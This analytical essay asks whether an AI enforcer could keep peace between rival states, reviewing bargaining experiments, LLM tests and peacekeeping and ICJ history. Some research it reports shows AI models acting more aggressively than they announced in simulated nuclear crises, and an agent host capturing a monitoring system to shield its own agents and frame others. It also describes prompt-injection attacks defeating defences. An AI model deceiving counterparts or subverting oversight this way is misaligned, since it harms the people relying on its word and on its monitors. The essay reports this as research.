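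Hörner and colleagues had proved that binding power adds nothing to the best mediation scheme, but the experiment suggests that it might help considerably when people make mistakes. In the sessions where half of the players were strong, the computer read about 63.5% of reports as claims of strength. It withdrew from half of the pairs in which both players claimed to be strong, or about 0.635² × 0.5 = 20% of all pairs. In total, 45% of pairs ended in conflict, so about 25% must have fought because someone rejected a proposal. If the proposals had been binding and the players had sent the same reports, peace would have risen from 55% to about 80%. The same calculation for the other sessions gives a rise from 46% to about 70%. Nobody tested this, and players might have reported differently or refused to take part if they had known the terms would be binding.

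### Punishing war when power is shifting

*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013) tested what happens when a third party makes war unprofitable. In the experiment's game, players A and B divide 10 points over two stages, and each loses 2 points if they fight. They are equally strong in the first stage, so each would end up with 3 points if they fought then. A is stronger in the second stage, when B would get only 1 point by fighting. A makes an offer in the first stage but can change it in the second, so B should expect to get only about 1 point by waiting, and should therefore attack in the first stage.

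Quek recruited 64 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first five rounds, 75% of the pairs playing this game went to war. Other pairs played a version with a third player, who could attack after any war and take everything that A and B had left. Only 22% of those pairs went to war. The rates were already 80% and 15% in the first round, so the students did not need to learn about the danger by experience. Every student in the third role chose to attack when given the chance.

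Quek calls this "inadvertent enforcement", because the third player wants the spoils and has no interest in peace. The third player also punished only war, so A remained free to break its first-stage promise, whereas a machine enforcing a treaty would have held A to it. In another experiment in the thesis, outside enforcement in its simplest form also significantly reduced war.

After five rounds, Quek changed the rules so that the third player could attack only B. Among students who had previously played without a third player, war fell from 80% in the fifth round to 42% in the sixth. All the wars in the sixth round broke out in the second stage, after B had seen A's final offer. The threat had stopped B from attacking early out of fear but had not made B willing to accept bad terms.

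The terms did get worse for B. Among students who had already been playing with a third player, A's average final offer fell from 3.2 points to 2.0 once only B was in danger. War was no more common than before, so a biased enforcer kept the peace about as well as an even-handed one. If biased enforcement can still work, a government has good reason to ask whom the machine can hurt as well as whether it would prevent war.

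In a second experiment, A could cut its own military investment in the first stage, giving up its later advantage. In theory A should always do this, because it could then keep almost 7 points in a peaceful deal, compared with 3 if B attacked at once. Only 51% of the students playing A made the cut. War broke out in 20% of pairs when A made the cut and in 77% when it did not. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the students who chose to disarm and those who did not, since Quek could not assign that choice at random. The cut was also instantly visible and irreversible, which a rival could not assume about cuts to a real arsenal.

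Hidden information had less effect in Quek's experiments, where keeping some facts private did not significantly increase war. When players could pay to send a threat, those with high resolve were much more likely to do so, but their opponents were not significantly more likely to back down. In a related survey experiment, a more expensive military mobilisation did not make a threat significantly more believable. These results raise the possibility that expensive signals persuade people less than the theory assumes, in which case a machine that could verify strength directly would be more useful. They don't show that hidden information is harmless between states, since a small experiment may miss a real effect.

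### A longer future can make things worse

People often keep promises because they expect to meet again, but that expectation may not replace an enforcer when power is shifting. A longer future then gives the declining side more to fear. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested this with 72 students in 2009.

Player A offers B a share of a prize worth 1. If B refuses, each pays 0.2 and they draw lots for the prize in this and all later rounds. A has a 30% chance of winning the draw in the first round and a 70% chance afterwards. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c is B's cost of fighting, B should refuse any first offer when

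δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

When δ is 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.19 and the right-hand side is 0.018, so B should fight. When δ is 0.3, the left-hand side is −0.09, so A can avoid a fight by offering B 0.73 of the first prize.

After playing through the whole experiment once, the students refused 63% of first offers when the future was likely to be long and 51% when it was likely to be short. That difference could be chance (p = 0.08), but it was much clearer among generous offers. When A offered at least 0.7, B refused 61% of the time with a long future and 35% with a short one. In the first run, the overall refusal rates were almost the same for long and short futures, though B already refused more of the generous offers when the future was long (43% against 24%). The students apparently understood the danger better with practice.

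These results support the idea that repeated dealings are a poor substitute for enforcement between a rising state and a declining one. But a machine that enforced promises would not have prevented all of the fighting. In the sessions with a short future, theory predicts no conflict, yet B refused about half of the offers. The average offer in those sessions was 0.63, well below the 0.73 that B should have insisted on. Much of the conflict was therefore a disagreement over terms in which no one had broken a promise.

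### Agreements with nothing to back them

Some people keep agreements even when breaking them would earn them more. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, had pairs compete 30 times for an indivisible prize of 100 points, worth a dollar. They could accept the result of a coin toss or fight by spending points, with each player's chance of winning equal to their share of the total spent. In a fight, a purely selfish player would spend 25 points and gain 25 on average. Accepting the result leaves the loser of the toss with nothing, so a selfish player who loses the toss should always fight.

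Kimbrough and colleagues ran three versions of an experiment in which software could toss a coin between two players, with 198 people in all, and most losers of the toss accepted the result. In one version, the software tossed the coin automatically. In the other two, it did so only if both players asked for it, either free or for 5 points each.

| | Automatic toss | Optional free toss | Optional toss costing 5 points each |
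|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Rounds without conflict | 54% | 41% | 20% |

Charging for the toss made the players who used it more likely to keep their word, probably because the fee deterred those who didn't intend to accept a loss. It may also have encouraged reciprocity, since each player could see that the other had paid. But so few pairs were willing to pay that conflict was much more common overall. The same could happen if a machine enforcer required a large deposit. Those who joined might be unusually reliable, while the most dangerous rivals stayed outside.

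The players kept the same partner for all 30 rounds, so whoever lost one toss could expect to win others if both kept to the agreement. Rivals over a throne or a holy city have no later tosses to make up for a loss. The results therefore support trading concessions across many small disputes more than they support a single toss for an irreplaceable prize.

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, compared binding and non-binding deals in which one player could offer the other money to avoid a contest. Binding deals prevented more conflict, as theory predicts, but about 30% of recipients rejected binding offers, choosing a costly fight over a certain payment that they may have considered unfair. Non-binding payments also saved resources, mainly because players who had exchanged them spent less when they fought.

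The stronger side in a conflict may not agree to settle it by a binding coin toss. In *When Parity Promotes Peace* (2014), Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields predicted that evenly matched players would agree to a binding toss, while a much stronger player would prefer to fight. The toss prevented some conflicts between evenly matched players. It also prevented some between unequal players, so a few strong players accepted worse odds than fighting would have given them.

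### Choosing to live under punishment

In most of these experiments, the players had no say in whether anyone would punish them. Economists have used public goods games to study what people choose when they do have a say. In these games, each member of a group can keep money or pay it into a common fund that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone pays, but each member does better by keeping the money and still benefiting from what the others pay. States face a similar temptation to build up arms while others hold back.

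Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let people choose repeatedly between a community whose members could punish one another and one that allowed no punishment. Only about a third chose the community with punishment at first. Contributions to the common fund were high there and collapsed in the other community, and over 30 rounds almost everyone moved to the community with punishment.

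This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that small early agreements will win sceptics over to an enforcer. But the players could see how the other community was doing and could switch communities every round, so a bad choice cost them only one round's earnings. A state that had handed its weapons to a machine could not reverse its decision so easily, and it would have few other groups of states to learn from. The members also punished each other themselves, so the experiment did not test whether they would arm a separate authority.

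Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, came closer to that question. Members of a group first decided whether to join an institution that would penalise its participants for not contributing. The institution was set up only if everyone who joined then voted for it. Anyone who stayed out escaped the penalties but still benefited from the common fund.

Suppose four people each have 10, and every unit contributed returns 0.4 to each of them. If nobody contributes, each keeps 10. If all four join an institution that binds them to contribute everything, each gets 16. If only three join, they get 12 each, while the fourth contributes nothing and gets 22. The three are still better off than they would be without the institution, so selfish players should go ahead without the fourth.

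Kosfeld and colleagues found that participants were often unwilling to set up an institution unless everyone joined, and most of the institutions they did set up included everyone. Their refusal could put pressure on a holdout, who would lose the benefit if the institution failed, but it could also leave the group without an institution that would have helped most of them. The United States and China might likewise be unwilling to bind themselves to an agreement if a third country could go on developing AI.

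### What the experimenter supplies

Students playing for a few dollars are an imperfect guide to governments. Kimbrough and colleagues paid their subjects an average of $25.24, of which $20 was for taking part. A government might not give up a province to honour a coin toss, even if a student would give up a dollar. Larger stakes might also lead people to study the rules more carefully and make fewer of the careless mistakes that undermined the computer mediator.

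Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would respond to a longer future in the opposite way to students, and thinks leaders' experience might bring their behaviour closer to what the theory predicts. But the length of the future made a bigger difference to Tingley's students once they had practised, and a government may face a given crisis only once. Governments also decide through advisers, generals and ministers who may want different things. Quek (2015) tried to narrow the gap between the laboratory and real governments by comparing experimental results with Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War. Such a comparison can show that leaders reasoned in a similar way, but not that a percentage measured among students applies to states.

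The size of an effect is therefore much less likely than its direction to carry over outside the laboratory. Quek's third player cut the war rate by more than two-thirds, but it punished with certainty and could not lose. A real enforcer might arrive late, misjudge who had attacked, or lose.

A more serious limitation is that the laboratory already had an impartial enforcer. In every experiment, somebody whom the players had reason to trust wrote the rules, ran the software and paid out the winnings. Even when a mediator's proposals were not binding, a player who had accepted one could not attack the next day. When the loser of a coin toss clicked "Agree", that player gave up the prize for that round. Quek's players could rely on a military cut because the program carried it out. Nobody had to negotiate over who should build the enforcer, what it should be allowed to do or how to stop a rival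 from capturing it.

That makes the experiments more useful for judging how people might behave under an enforcer than whether they would create one. Gürerk and colleagues let people choose their institutions, as did Kosfeld and colleagues, but the experimenter still guaranteed that each institution would work as described. A harder test would let each player pay to tamper secretly with the enforcer before both decided whether to join. Honest players would then have to weigh the chance that their opponent had already tampered with it, as governments would have to.

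## Tests of present AI systems as negotiators, mediators and judges

The experimenters' software could be impartial because it only had to apply simple rules to a simple game. An enforcer between states would also have to interpret evidence and treaties, and the obvious candidate today is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have had such models play national leaders in nuclear crises, mediate disputes over online purchases, sign contracts with each other and judge imaginary war crimes. These studies give some idea of whether present systems are consistent, even-handed and hard to manipulate, though none tests an AI system that can use force against states.

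### Promises under pressure

An enforcer's threats and assurances are of little use unless it acts on them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) compared what models announced with what they did in 21 simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an action and then privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

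Over 329 turns, the models did what they had announced about 70% of the time, though Gemini did so only 50% of the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but 70% of its mid-level actions and 60% of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. Grouping the results by the level of the action may exaggerate this contrast, because an action that is more aggressive than announced is more likely to fall in a higher group.

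GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it faced a deadline. It won none of its open-ended games against the other models but 75% of those with a time limit, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and all of the timed ones. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign on the 19th, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

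Supporters of a machine enforcer hope that small early agreements would build trust in it. In these games, Claude's good record in small matters would have misled its opponents about how it would act in large ones, and GPT-5.2's restraint did mislead Gemini. But the models were playing leaders who wanted to win and were free to bluff, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a model trained to enforce a treaty would act. All three companies have also since replaced these models with stronger ones. The results are more useful for designing tests, because they suggest that a trial that never puts an enforcer under high stakes and time pressure could miss the behaviour that matters most.

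### Mediators in human disputes

Models look good as mediators when people judge their messages. Hale, Kim and colleagues, in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, showed 106 people a quarrel between an online buyer and seller over a basketball jersey, with one intervention by GPT-4 and one by an untrained human. The raters did not know which was which, and 71 preferred GPT-4's. In a second study of 98 live disputes, outcomes were better when the human mediator's behavior was closer to what a model would have done. This is a correlation, and Hale and colleagues say their results don't definitively show that models can mediate.

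In a later experiment, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play the seller in the same quarrel against an angry AI buyer. Disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with a mediator based on GPT-5, 54% with no mediator and 58% with an untrained human mediator. Each group had only 50 to 59 disputes, so these differences could easily be chance (p = 0.53). The AI mediator suggested trade-offs at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators, and sellers' messages became less negative after it intervened. Raters in the earlier study preferred AI messages two to one, but this experiment does not clearly show that AI mediation leads to more settlements.

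The experiment also left out what makes mediation between armed rivals difficult. The mediator could see how much each side valued each issue, and sellers had a reason to be truthful because their bonuses depended on their stated priorities. In Hörner and colleagues' model, the mediator must also be ready to walk away, but in this experiment only the buyer or the seller could.

Rivals would also want to inspect the model, which is easiest if its weights are public. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, a 2025 test of models on online arguments, closed models such as GPT and Claude consistently did better than open ones. If that gap persists, governments may have to choose between a mediator they can inspect and one that performs better.

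### Agents under contracts and sanctions

Governments might let their own AI agents do some of the bargaining, so it matters whether such agents cooperate when someone enforces their promises. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to earn as many points as they could in four games where each player gains by exploiting the others. In the basic games, the models almost always exploited each other. The researchers then added different arrangements and measured how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved.

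| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Changing partners, with a record of each one's past behaviour | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays on behalf of those who delegate to it | 70% |
| A contract with automatic payments | 80% |

In one of the games, a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 1.5 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5, which is less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector also yields 1.5, which is more than the 1 from defecting. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

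The "mediator" in this experiment has more power than one that only recommends terms, because it makes the moves for every player that delegates to it. It can cooperate only if the others have delegated too. Weaker models often failed to delegate even when delegating was the best choice. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones, mediators and contracts both brought cooperation to almost 100%.

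The agents also wrote the contracts and the mediators' rules, then voted on them. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. One of the two exceptions was contracts in the trust game, the only one of the four games in which the players' positions differed. Rivals of unequal strength might have similar trouble agreeing. They would also lack the experiment's guarantee that software would make every payment exactly as the contract required.

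Penalties worked less well in a messier setting. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all using one of xAI's Grok models. The agents could work, vote, steal, intimidate each other and burn down buildings. In some runs the software blocked all crimes. In others it allowed them but penalised an offender if someone reported the crime and there was proof.

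Refusal necessarily stopped every crime. Penalties had a mixed effect. The town had 191 crimes over five runs without enforcement, 267 with penalties, and 260 with penalties when a signed record of every action supplied the proof. One agent, Anchor, committed most of them. Crimes by the other nine fell from 39 to 18 with penalties, and to 9 with the signed record. Agents reported few crimes in these runs, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues made reporting easier in a further study. One agent received 54 of the 57 penalties in that study, and the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn per agent.

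Anchor was instructed to stir up conflict, so unsurprisingly the prospect of more conflict did not deter it. In the bargaining models, any large enough penalty keeps the peace because every player is assumed to weigh it against the gain. Anchor's case suggests that an AI agent might not weigh it at all, depending on its instructions and training. An enforcer that can block an action, such as a chip that will not run a forbidden computation, does not depend on the other side's reasoning.

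In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which sometimes ran the system that checked everyone's actions. When it ran the system honestly, there were no crimes. When it cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. The other agents kept filing reports, but none proposed expelling an agent of the cheating organisation, although they could have. A government that relied on AI agents like these to notice a captured enforcer might get no warning.

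To fix this, Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed the host. Each organisation kept a copy of the signed record and checked every new entry against fixed rules, and the same cheating then produced no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. The researchers designed this system themselves, tested it with one model and gave the agents no way to attack it. It also worked because every action in the town was an entry in the record, whereas a government can move a missile without recording it.

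### Whether the verdict depends on the country

An impartial judge should reach the same verdict if the parties swap places. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran a close version of this test in *Poli-Bias* on seven models from the United States, Europe and China. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country violates international law against another, and asked each model to classify the act, rate its severity, or defend the attacker or the victim. They then swapped the two countries' names and asked again. Another model compared the two answers and scored the differences from 0 to 15, where 0 means equal treatment.

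All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional countries or real ones at peace. The gap between the two groups' scores ranged from 0.5 points for Google's Gemma-4-31B to 2.1 for the Chinese model Qwen3.5-122B. Rewording a scenario's first sentence also changed the answers, so some of the inconsistency was unrelated to the countries involved. Swapping the names of rivals added about 1.2 points to the inconsistency caused by rewording. On average, the models were least even-handed with China and Taiwan, followed by Russia and Ukraine.

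Some of the unevenness came from models refusing to judge. In 22% of the contested cases, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the scenario as false for one country and accepted it for the other. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on contested cases, partly because it refused both versions of many scenarios. A court that declined every hard case would also treat the parties equally, but it would not resolve their disputes.

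In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) tested four older or smaller models, one of them Chinese, on 722 records from the UN Security Council. Compared with the countries' actual conduct, the models tended to overstate opposition by China and Russia and support by the United States, Britain and France. In one test, the models had to guess which permanent member had vetoed a resolution that had in fact passed, and they mostly named Russia. Russia's history of vetoes could make that a fair guess, but a judge that relies on a country's reputation when evidence is missing is not applying the rules evenly, even if its guesses are often right.

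Hiding the countries' names might help. When Abboud and colleagues concealed them from the model that did the scoring, its scores barely changed, which suggests that a model can compare two legal arguments without knowing whose they are. A treaty judge could receive a power reading from "Party 1" and decide whether it exceeded a cap. Concealment would be harder in a dispute over a naval clash, because the judge would need a map, which would probably reveal the countries. Larger models in two families were also more even-handed than smaller ones, so bias may shrink as models grow, though these tests were all in English. *Same question, different history* (2026) cites evidence that models portray contested figures differently depending on the language of the question, which would matter for a treaty with equally valid English and Chinese texts.

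### Getting the same question right every time

A judge can also be unfair by being erratic. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a group counted as passed only if a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, the average fell to 86%.

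If each try had an independent 3% chance of failing, a model would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The higher figure shows that mistakes cluster in particular questions. An enforcer that ran the same model several times and took a majority vote would therefore remove fewer errors than it would if the mistakes were independent, since the copies would tend to misjudge the same evidence.

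These figures don't predict how often an enforcer would err, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong. Individual people also answered only 91% of the original questions correctly. The trust a rival would need before joining depends on the risk of capture as well, so the 86% figure doesn't measure it. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. This pattern is more worrying than the error rate for an inspector, which might have to count launchers in satellite photographs.

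### What can be proved and what can only be tested

Someone who wants a particular verdict from an AI judge can search for the inputs that produce it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past 12 recent defences against manipulation, most of them more than 90% of the time. They also cite Willison's warning that if an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted material and can send messages out, an attacker can plant text that makes it leak the data. An AI treaty inspector would have all three features, because it would read a state's secrets, read files that the state may have doctored, and report to the state's rival.

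One defense against planted text is to build the protection outside the model. A system called CaMeL takes its plan only from the original trusted request, so planted text cannot change the plan. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Planted text might still mislead the model about what a document contains, but it could not make the agent send the document to someone.

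Mathematical proof can provide such guarantees for ordinary software. In formal verification, a computer checks a proof that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, such as never crashing with a memory error. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert, a compiler that turns C code into processor instructions, among the first large successes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues restricted the rules for their shared record to kinds that a computer can always finish checking.

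Nobody can yet prove such things about the judgement of a large model. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's researchers had long aimed to understand fully how their models work, but this has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on safety tools that could be useful within 18 months. Some of these tools translate a model's internal activity into words. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They are becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

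Cammarata is more hopeful, and argues as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, inspectors could learn much more about a jointly trained enforcer than they can today. But knowing what most of its neurons respond to would not prove that the enforcer will never misjudge a case.

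An enforcer would contain both ordinary software and an AI model. The software could hold the records, count the votes and control what leaves the machine, while the model interpreted evidence and unclear clauses.

| Part of the enforcer | What a proof could show | What would still need testing or inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Record of reports and verdicts | Nobody can change an entry unnoticed without the signing keys | Whether the original report was true |
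| Numerical limits, such as a cap on computing power | The program applies the same comparison to every country | Whether the meters are accurate and cover every site |
| Outgoing messages | The program sends only one of a few permitted words | Whether timing or power use gives anything else away |
| Authorisation of force | No order goes out without the required approvals or above a set limit | Whether the weapons obey, and whether anyone has coerced the people approving |
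| Reading of evidence and unclear clauses | Very little at present | Accuracy, consistency, bias and resistance to manipulation |

The second row is the strongest case for a machine. A short program that never reads a country's name will give the same verdict when the names are swapped, and both rivals can check the proof themselves. But the proof assumes that the hardware works as described, and it covers only the written specification, so a perfectly verified program will still enforce a badly drafted cap.

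Testing provides much weaker evidence when failures are rare and serious. To be 95% confident that a model wrongly orders an attack in fewer than one crisis in a thousand, its makers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. Those trials would have to resemble real crises, including ones where a government tries to deceive the machine, and the makers would have to repeat them whenever they changed the model. Rivals could avoid some of this testing by limiting the model to recommending findings and requiring people to approve any use of force, but they would then have to trust each other's officials again.

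## The record of human guarantors, automatic sanctions and binding courts

People already do some of the enforcement that a machine would take over. Foreign troops guard ceasefires, judges rule on treaties, and in 2025 three European governments used a clause designed to restore UN sanctions on Iran without a great-power veto. These arrangements offer some evidence of what outside enforcement achieves and how often states agree to it when they could refuse.

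### Guarantees after civil wars

Walter (1997) found in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that negotiation ended 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Two states can make peace and keep their armies, while rebels usually have to disarm and live under one government with the people they were fighting. Once disarmed, they cannot enforce the rest of the deal. Walter also found that civil war talks always succeeded if an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the fighters' goals, ideology or ethnicity. Without such a guarantor, talks usually failed.

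Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, uses data on every civil war fought between 1940 and 1992. Walter argues that factions carry out a settlement when they have outside protection during demobilisation and a guaranteed share of power in the first postwar government. A guarantor therefore also needed a settlement with suitable power-sharing terms. The most dangerous period was temporary, so this research provides little evidence about an enforcer that has to hold two rivals to their promises forever.

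The finding that guaranteed settlements "always" succeeded is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Only a fifth of the civil wars ended in negotiation, so there cannot have been many such settlements. If there were eight and all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

A bigger difficulty is that guarantors choose their cases. An outside power is more likely to offer a guarantee if it thinks the parties already want to settle, and those parties might have kept the peace anyway. But if guarantors go mainly to the most dangerous places, a simple comparison of cases with and without them will understate how much they help.

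Suppose 200 wars have just ended, of which 100 are easy cases and 100 are hard. Without a guarantor, war would return in 20% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. Guarantors go to 100 of the 200 cases, and 80 of those are the kind they prefer.

| | War returns with a guarantor | War returns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantors have no effect and prefer easy cases | 28% | 52% |
| Guarantors halve the risk and prefer hard cases | 26% | 28% |

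The useless guarantors appear to cut the risk by almost half, and the effective ones appear to do almost nothing.

Fortna (2004), in *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?*, addressed this problem by studying where peacekeepers go after civil wars, then controlling for conditions that might affect both the decision to send them and the difficulty of keeping the peace. Fortna found that peacekeepers do make peace more stable, and later estimated that they reduce the risk of renewed war by more than half. In 2008, the political scientists Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti matched wars that had UN missions with similar wars that did not. They also found that missions prolonged peace after a war, but found no sign that missions shortened wars still under way.

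These methods can adjust only for what researchers can measure. A faction's private wish for peace is hard to measure, and it probably affects both whether the faction admits peacekeepers and whether it returns to war. The evidence that peacekeepers help is fairly good, but the size of the effect is much less certain.

Earlier studies mostly compared having a UN mission with having none. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2016) used detailed records of who served in each mission and argued, from bargaining models of civil war, that the number and type of personnel matter. This may be because, in these models, observers can ease an information problem, but protecting a faction that has disarmed requires troops.

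The closest evidence on rival states is Fortna's *Interstate Peacekeeping*, which finds that peacekeepers significantly lengthen peace after wars between states, again after accounting for where they are sent. Most of these missions have been far too weak to defeat either army. Their success suggests that watching a border and making an attack harder to disguise can help a good deal to keep the peace, even without much power to punish.

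But because they are weak, they depend on consent. Israel had never allowed the UN force in the Sinai on its side of the border. In May 1967 Egypt told the force to leave. It left, and war began within three weeks.

A force that stays in place may still fail to act. In April 1994, extremists in Rwanda murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers. Belgium then withdrew its troops, and the Security Council voted to cut the UN force from about 2,500 to 270, although the genocide had already begun. A machine with no soldiers to lose or voters to answer to might have stayed, if its makers had given it the means and nobody had the authority to recall it.

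### Ukraine's assurances

The Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 is the best-known modern promise of security without enforcement. Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, although Moscow still controlled the launch codes. In return, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in English because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight. The memorandum created no inspector, court or penalty. It committed the signatories to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered nuclear aggression, but Russia has a veto there.

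Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. This fits the danger the theory describes, in which a weaker side gives up an asset for a promise that nobody will enforce. It doesn't prove that a stronger guarantee would have deterred Russia, or that Ukraine could have turned the weapons it inherited into a working deterrent.

Ukraine now wants stronger guarantees. On 4 December 2026 its negotiators met American envoys and officials from five European countries, the EU and NATO. Their joint statement, published by the British Prime Minister's Office, called postwar guarantees "essential to a comprehensive settlement" and urged Russia to agree on a date for talks. The guarantees were still under discussion. *Расторгнуть контакт* (Rublev and Fenin, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, reports that the United States is offering guarantees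 outside NATO, while Russia opposes foreign troops in Ukraine and any NATO presence there.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the thing that would make the promise hard to break. Russia might object to NATO troops because it fears them, or because it wants to keep the option of attacking again. An enforcer that Russia trusted to be neutral would address the fear but not the desire to keep that option.

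Human guarantors also have their own interests. UNN's *The Trump administration wants Ukraine and Russia to reach a peace agreement* (2026) relays media reports that Washington is pressing Kyiv to settle by January 2027, before a new Congress can increase support for Ukraine. If the reports are right, the main prospective guarantor is also pushing one of the parties to sign. Elections would still influence the governments that wrote a machine enforcer's rules, even though the machine itself would not face them.

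### A world court that needs permission

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states, and UN members must obey its judgments in their own cases. But it can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. States can consent to a single case, join a treaty that sends disputes to the court, or accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction in advance, which lets any other state that has accepted it sue them.

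Iceland accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in February 2026, bringing the total to 75 states, according to ASIL's *International Law in Brief* (2026). That is 39% of UN members. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, counted 74 before Iceland joined, 58 of them with at least one substantive reservation. Only about one UN member in twelve had accepted without such a reservation. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain has a declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction in force, and Penny thinks it probably has no compulsory effect.

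Canada's history shows how a government can accept a court and still avoid being judged. In 1970 Canada excluded disputes over its new controls on coastal fishing and Arctic pollution from the court's jurisdiction. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau told parliament that Canada supported the rule of law but would not litigate vital issues on which the law was inadequate. In May 1994 Canada also excluded disputes over its policing of fishing in the north-west Atlantic. Two days later, a law extending this policing beyond Canadian waters came into force. The following March, Canadian officials boarded a Spanish trawler on the high seas and forced it into port. Spain sued, but the court declined the case because of the 1994 exclusion.

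In June 2023 Iran sued Canada over the immunity of states and their property, one day after accepting the court's jurisdiction for disputes of that kind only. Two months later Canada changed its own declaration accepting the court's jurisdiction. Any state that wants to sue Canada under the declaration must now give six months' written notice, and Canada can amend or end its acceptance at once, so it can leave before the case starts. The change does not get Canada out of the case Iran had already filed, because a state cannot withdraw consent once the court's jurisdiction over a case is established. Britain had adopted a similar arrangement in 2017, and Latvia in 2019.

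In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued it for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting the Contra rebels, the United States announced that its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. But it had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of any withdrawal, and in November 1984 the court held it to that promise. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985 and gave notice in October that it was ending its acceptance altogether. The court ruled against it in June 1986. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance, the United States vetoed the resolution.

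The United States therefore withdrew after losing on whether the court could hear the case, but before losing the case itself. France ended its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. In 2005 the United States left the agreement that let the court hear disputes over consular rights, after losing a case about Mexicans on death row. China and Russia do not accept the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

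These examples show that powerful states sometimes leave, but they do not show how often, because they include only cases in which a state left. In October 1984, six weeks before the ruling on jurisdiction in the Nicaragua case, a panel of the same court drew a sea boundary between the United States and Canada in the Gulf of Maine. Both countries accepted the result, though neither got all it had asked for. They had chosen to send the court only that question, and neither risked much more than fishing grounds and possible oil. The contrast supports starting an enforcer with a narrow mandate, but it offers little hope that a great power would let a court judge its use of force.

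### A trade court with no judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) had a stronger court. Every member had to accept its jurisdiction, and a government that ignored a ruling could face authorised trade retaliation. Appeals went to a seven-seat Appellate Body, which needed at least three seats filled to hear a case. Filling a seat required the consent of every WTO member.

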